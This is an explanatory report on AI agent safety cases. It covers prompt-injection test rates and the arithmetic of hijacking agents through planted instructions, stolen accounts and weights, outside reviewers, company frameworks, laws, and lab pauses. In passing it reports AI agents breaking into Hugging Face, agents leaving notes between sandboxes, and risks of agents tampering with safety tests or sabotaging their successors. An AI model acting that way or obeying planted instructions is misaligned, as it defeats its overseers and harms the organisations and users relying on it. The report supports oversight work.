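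Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks overstates its resistance, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding tasks used in the test, with 200 attempts at each. Without detectors for planted instructions, 56.9% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. With them, 12.8% did, and the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, since a real one wouldn't know the exact task and would risk detection with every attempt. That argument is reasonable for a stranger who sends a single email, but less so for a patient attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it.

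The hacking classifier, a safeguard against harmful users, also weakened the agent's protection against hijacking by outsiders. In the test without detectors, it passed about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. Every successful attack was on that model, and none were on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A developer that tested the two safeguards separately would have missed this.

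Attacks succeeded less often when the agent was browsing the web. Without safeguards, Fable 5.1 followed planted instructions in 2.6% of attempts. When Anthropic turned on both the detectors and a check that blocks dangerous actions, the model followed none in 110 test environments. However, the attacks had been developed against an older model, so they weren't tailored to these defences.

A low success rate can still produce many incidents because planted text is easy to spread. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, an email sent to a million inboxes that agents summarise would hijack about 1,000 agents. The developer can't ban the sender, who has no account. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's counterarguments is that criminals have a strong financial incentive to hijack agents for free computing, yet nobody is known to have done so on a large scale. This is some evidence against the risk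 of mass hijacking for computing power, but little evidence against the risk of a single attack aimed at valuable data.

The best protection is to limit what a hijacked agent could do. The imaginary research agent reads training documents that strangers wrote, so any of them could contain an instruction meant to hijack it. If the agent that reads them can't send data outside the company or change shared code, the instruction can't make it do either.

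### When somebody else gets the model

Anyone who steals a login can do whatever its owner could. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed off the access the same day.

Anthropic now keeps records of all use of its strongest models for 30 days to catch misuse that no single request reveals. ai.rud.is notes that the company had caught several attacks from compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests. The records reduce customers' privacy, but without them a developer could ban an account only on the evidence of one exchange.

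Stolen weights are worse, because the thief can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't run classifiers, keep records or ban users. Anthropic's protections cover theft by criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not by the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic believes no leading developer can currently stop. Better safeguards also make theft more attractive by closing easier routes to misuse. A safety case that assumes nobody steals the weights should therefore name the attackers it leaves out. An attacker could also train another model on the agent's answers (distillation), and Anthropic says its defences against this are not yet highly robust.

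### What a developer can claim when similar models are free

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run the models without the developers' safeguards. If an open-weight model can do the same harm as a commercial agent, blocking a request to the agent may only send the attacker to that model. Anthropic made a version of this argument in June, when it found in tests that weaker models could also identify the software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. These models included Kimi K2.7, from a family of open-weight models.

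Suppose 100 attackers each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm with the developer's agent and a 6% chance with the best open-weight model. The developer's safeguards turn away 90 of them, who then use the open-weight model.

| Situation | Serious attacks through the agent | Through the open-weight model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not released | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Released with safeguards | 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
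| Released without safeguards | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The safeguards cut harm through the agent by 90% but total harm by only 36%. The developer could fairly claim that releasing the protected agent adds 0.4 attacks, but not that the safeguards prevented nine. If the open-weight model became as useful as the agent, there would be ten attacks in all three situations, and the safeguards would no longer reduce the total.

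The argument works only if the open-weight model is comparable. According to ai.rud.is, the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but Anthropic said when it released Mythos 5 that the model had the strongest hacking abilities of any model. To settle such a disagreement, a developer would have to give both models the same tools and the same long tasks. Finding a few known flaws, as in the Amazon case, is too narrow a test to show that two models would be equally useful for a whole attack. Some attackers still steal access to commercial models, which suggests that open-weight models are only a partial substitute.

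A developer also shouldn't use a competitor's release to excuse harm through its own agent. If the case sets a limit on the harm the agent causes, a free alternative doesn't change whether the agent exceeds that limit. The comparison belongs in a separate, dated claim about added risk, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind.

This reasoning does not apply to planted instructions. An outsider who wants a company's messages has to hijack the agent that can read them, and a free model would not give the outsider that access.

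## Review the case and decide whether to deploy

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to deploy the agent, so someone else has to check it. In nuclear power, a regulator reads the operator's case and can refuse a licence. No regulator in the United States or the European Union licenses AI agents this way. AI companies choose their own reviewers, negotiate what those reviewers can see, and then decide for themselves whether to deploy. According to Kahn, OpenAI stressed in September that people, rather than agents, "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but those people work for OpenAI.

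A review can change the decision even if the reviewers accept most of the case. For the imaginary research agent, the chance of a catastrophe over six months must not exceed one in 100,000, or ten in a million. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent may have recognized its alignment tests as tests, and so doubles the estimated risk that the agent will tamper with the next model's safety tests.

| Pathway (chances in a million) | Developer's estimate | After the review | After removing access to the tests |
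|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running outside the company | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering with safety tests | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Intruder with a stolen account | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pathways nobody has listed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 6 |

The case passes on the developer's figures but fails on the reviewer's. The company could try to show that the reviewer is wrong, or store the approved tests where the agent can't change them. It shouldn't raise the limit, because a limit doesn't restrain anyone if the company raises it after a bad result.

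### What a reviewer needs to see

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how an outside review works. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its report, a draft critique by an internal team, and unpublished test data. METR listed facts it expected its verdict to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. It also interviewed key staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It then graded each major claim on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed.

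The process improved the report before the public saw it. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the original ones. METR still had to take the company's word for some facts, and at the time it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

The access a reviewer needs depends on the argument.

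| Argument | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Inability | A version of the model without refusals, and enough computing power to get its best performance |
| Alignment | Training records, earlier versions of the model and its unedited reasoning |
| Oversight | Logs, a list of what the monitors cover, and permission to stage attacks on them |
| Safeguards | Every route to the model, including those reserved for staff and contractors |

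Reviewers also need to talk to staff, who know about problems that nobody wrote down. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Access alone isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

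### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of its risk reports in May and October 2026, but it removed nothing. A veto can affect a review even if no one uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure they can publish the rest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that six METR staff now have company equipment, a place to work in Anthropic's offices, and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that it can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

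METR published a first assessment under these deeper terms on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

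A reader therefore knows what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but can't check the reasoning. This matters especially because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. In 2025, by contrast, METR saw less and judged Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. A reviewer with deeper access is likely to see more commercially sensitive material, so the verdict may be better informed but harder for others to verify.

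*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules that bind accountants. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but the criteria don't cover friendships.

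Those ties don't show that METR's findings are biased, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank can't send its supervisor away.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to limit reviewers' access, because reviewers who hold secrets become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

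### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes one of the more ambitious projects. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether anyone would detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, though it can redact confidential evidence behind it. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless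 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's staff will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can't publish results about such models. Their complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore learn of a serious fault in an internal model that Transluce couldn't disclose to the public.

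| Reviewer | What it can examine | Limits on publication | Independence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything the company's own risk assessors can | Redactions, but no veto | Can disclose redactions and say whether its findings depend on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Redactions, delays and confirmation of what staff say | Can publish unfavourable findings and explain what it couldn't assess |
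| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring records | Redactions and delays | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents | Redactions and delays; nothing on internal-only models | Takes no payment and can report which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Redactions and delays | Limited, since it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

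None of the four partners has the access Altman promised. Von Arx told NPR that only two seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz considers the partners credible and the projects valuable, but he thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from its pledge.

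Under any of these agreements, the company could still deploy an agent that a reviewer had concluded was unsafe. The reviewers' power comes from publishing that conclusion, so limits on when and what they can publish matter a great deal.

### What the companies have promised

A company's own safety framework partly determines whether it has to act on a bad review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to regular risk reports, but it no longer commits the company to keeping risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do.

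OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is closer to a rule about stopping. A model with a "high" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "critical" level needs them during development too. In August, OpenAI said it had to go beyond the current framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" rather than something it can already produce.

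Google DeepMind has the most explicit commitment to safety cases. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant dangerous-capability threshold. For models with advanced abilities in AI research, the company extended this review to large internal deployments, which matter most for an automated researcher. But the company runs the review itself, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it is.

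All three companies can rewrite these documents, as Anthropic did in February. Their promises are still useful because when a company changes them publicly, people can ask why.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. They must also justify that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the duties in the EU's AI Act some other way.

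The American state laws mostly require publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment, but they don't have to show that the risk is acceptable. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, though the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. SB 53 also requires companies to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

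New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

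| Rule | Must the company justify the risk before deploying? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in a report to the AI Office | Report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | No, only publish a summary of its assessment | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
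| Illinois SB 315 | No | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

An annual audit can show whether a company follows its procedures, but it happens too rarely to check each deployment, because companies now release new models every few months or even weeks.

### Three decisions

#### OpenAI's pause and the restrictions on Astra

OpenAI had reason to slow down in the summer of 2026, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required. Axios said this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slow one of its own models because of hacking risks.

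OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the work the company paused after the break-in. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued and researchers gathered more evidence of alignment.

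These were sensible responses to the arguments that had failed. OpenAI could no longer rely on its sandboxes or on Astra's inability to hack, so it strengthened isolation and monitoring. But it did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart the largest run, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met that condition. Kahn describes Astra as the first model OpenAI had rated critical for cybersecurity. The rating delayed Astra's release by weeks but did not prevent it, and the release had begun by early September.

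Anthropic declined a similar pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That was a weak reason, because Anthropic's own models had also hacked real systems during tests.

#### Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2

In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, although it was using the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Axios quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The decision should not be counted as a safety measure, since Anthropic did not present it as one.

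Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public and two of Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways, the ones involving other AI developers and governments, but the other six remain. Using the model to generate data could be riskier than selling it if the company trains later models on that data, because those models could inherit a hidden fault. The safety case for Model 2 therefore has to focus on what the model can change inside Anthropic.

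#### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

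Acting before an accident is better than acting after one, and the 14-day wait directly limits internal use. But Anthropic set a date for ending the training delay rather than a test to pass first. If the security work isn't finished by January, Anthropic should extend the delay. It would be easier to hold the company to this if it had named the result it was waiting for.

| | OpenAI's pause | Model 2 | Anthropic's delay |
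|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | A break-in and evidence of hacking ability | Routine development | Time for security and alignment work |
| What stopped | Some training, and research runs with weak isolation | Public release | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and secured work | Heavy internal use | Smaller-scale research |
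| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Why review has to begin before internal use

A review timed to public release would never cover Model 2, which has no release date. It would also have missed most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A misaligned model could sabotage its successor or run without permission inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and testers can't assess those procedures by testing the model. Evaluation awareness also makes a finished model's test results less reliable, so reviewers need deeper access.

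Existing reviews have also been slow. Anthropic's report, published in August, described its models as of July 15. METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20, 97 days after that date, and its review of the section on automated research on November 5, after 113 days. Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime. Reviewers who already work inside the company should be faster, since they don't have to request each document, but the company still has to delay deployment until they finish.

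An alternative is to review internal use on a regular schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, whether or not the companies planned to release the models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Regular reviews would have caught a model like Model 2, though an agent could still do a lot of harm between reviews.

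Before the research agent first runs with tools, the company could require a short review of the agent's sandbox, its accounts and how staff would shut it down. It could then require the full case before raising the number of copies from a few to 500. A public release would need another review, because strangers would choose the tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

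### What should reopen a case

A safety case can become wrong while the agent is in use, so the developer should decide in advance which events will reopen it.

| Event | What to check again | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case expires, or the model, its tools or its permissions change | Every claim that relied on the old description | The research agent gains access to purchasing |
| A test shows a new dangerous ability | Inability | The early evidence about Astra's hacking |
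| The agent crosses a limit, even harmlessly | Alignment and oversight | Notes between sandboxes at OpenAI in May |
| A safeguard is off or somebody gets past it | Safeguards | Anthropic's missing biological classifiers |
| A model becomes harder to monitor | Oversight | Astra's less informative reasoning |
| Another developer has an incident | The same assumptions in the developer's own case | Anthropic's search for break-ins after OpenAI's |

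A company doesn't always have to shut the agent down when it reopens a case. If a new jailbreak affects only public users, the company might keep using the agent internally. But someone has to decide what happens during the review, and it is risky to let the agent keep running until someone proves there is a problem, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack.

The company has since reversed the rule for its most urgent alerts. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. As in a safety case, the burden is on showing that the activity is safe. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, not counting pauses for false alarms.

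### Proposals for mandatory requirements

Several people who run these companies now say voluntary decisions aren't enough. Pachocki wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory safety requirements for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until such requirements exist.

OpenAI has since proposed successive limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger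 public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

Amodei's November proposals are more specific. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would be the biggest change, because a reviewer's objection could then lead to a binding decision.

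The proposed wait would also give reviewers time they lack now. How much it slowed AI development would depend on how much each new model contributes to its successor. If a new generation normally takes 180 days and nobody can start until the latest model is allowed to help, a wait of 60 to 90 days would make each generation take 33% to 50% longer. A 14-day wait, as in Anthropic's experiment, would add about 8%. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter.

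Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's current six-week delay in starting pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. This is a serious objection to treating such a delay as a way to slow AI down. It is a weaker objection to using the six weeks to secure the company's computers, as long as that work gets done. The estimate also suggests that a rule to slow progress would have to cover the smaller-scale research that Anthropic is continuing.

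Another objection is that the companies are asking for rules that would suit them. In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than small ones, and their experts would probably help write the tests.

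Limiting the rules to large developers, as New York does, would address the point about small competitors, but the large ones could still propose tests they expect to pass. OpenAI chose monitoring for the first check even though its newest model is harder to monitor than the previous one, which is some evidence against a purely selfish motive. But the threshold hasn't been settled, so OpenAI could still argue for one that Astra meets. Governments could reduce this danger by having their own specialists set the threshold and run the tests, with at least as much access as METR now has at Anthropic.

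Kahn points out that Pachocki's case for slowing down conflicts with his argument that defence needs stronger models quickly. A mandatory requirement would have to specify which takes priority when a lab says it needs a stronger model for defence but can't show that the model is safe. If defence always justified an exception, every developer could claim one.
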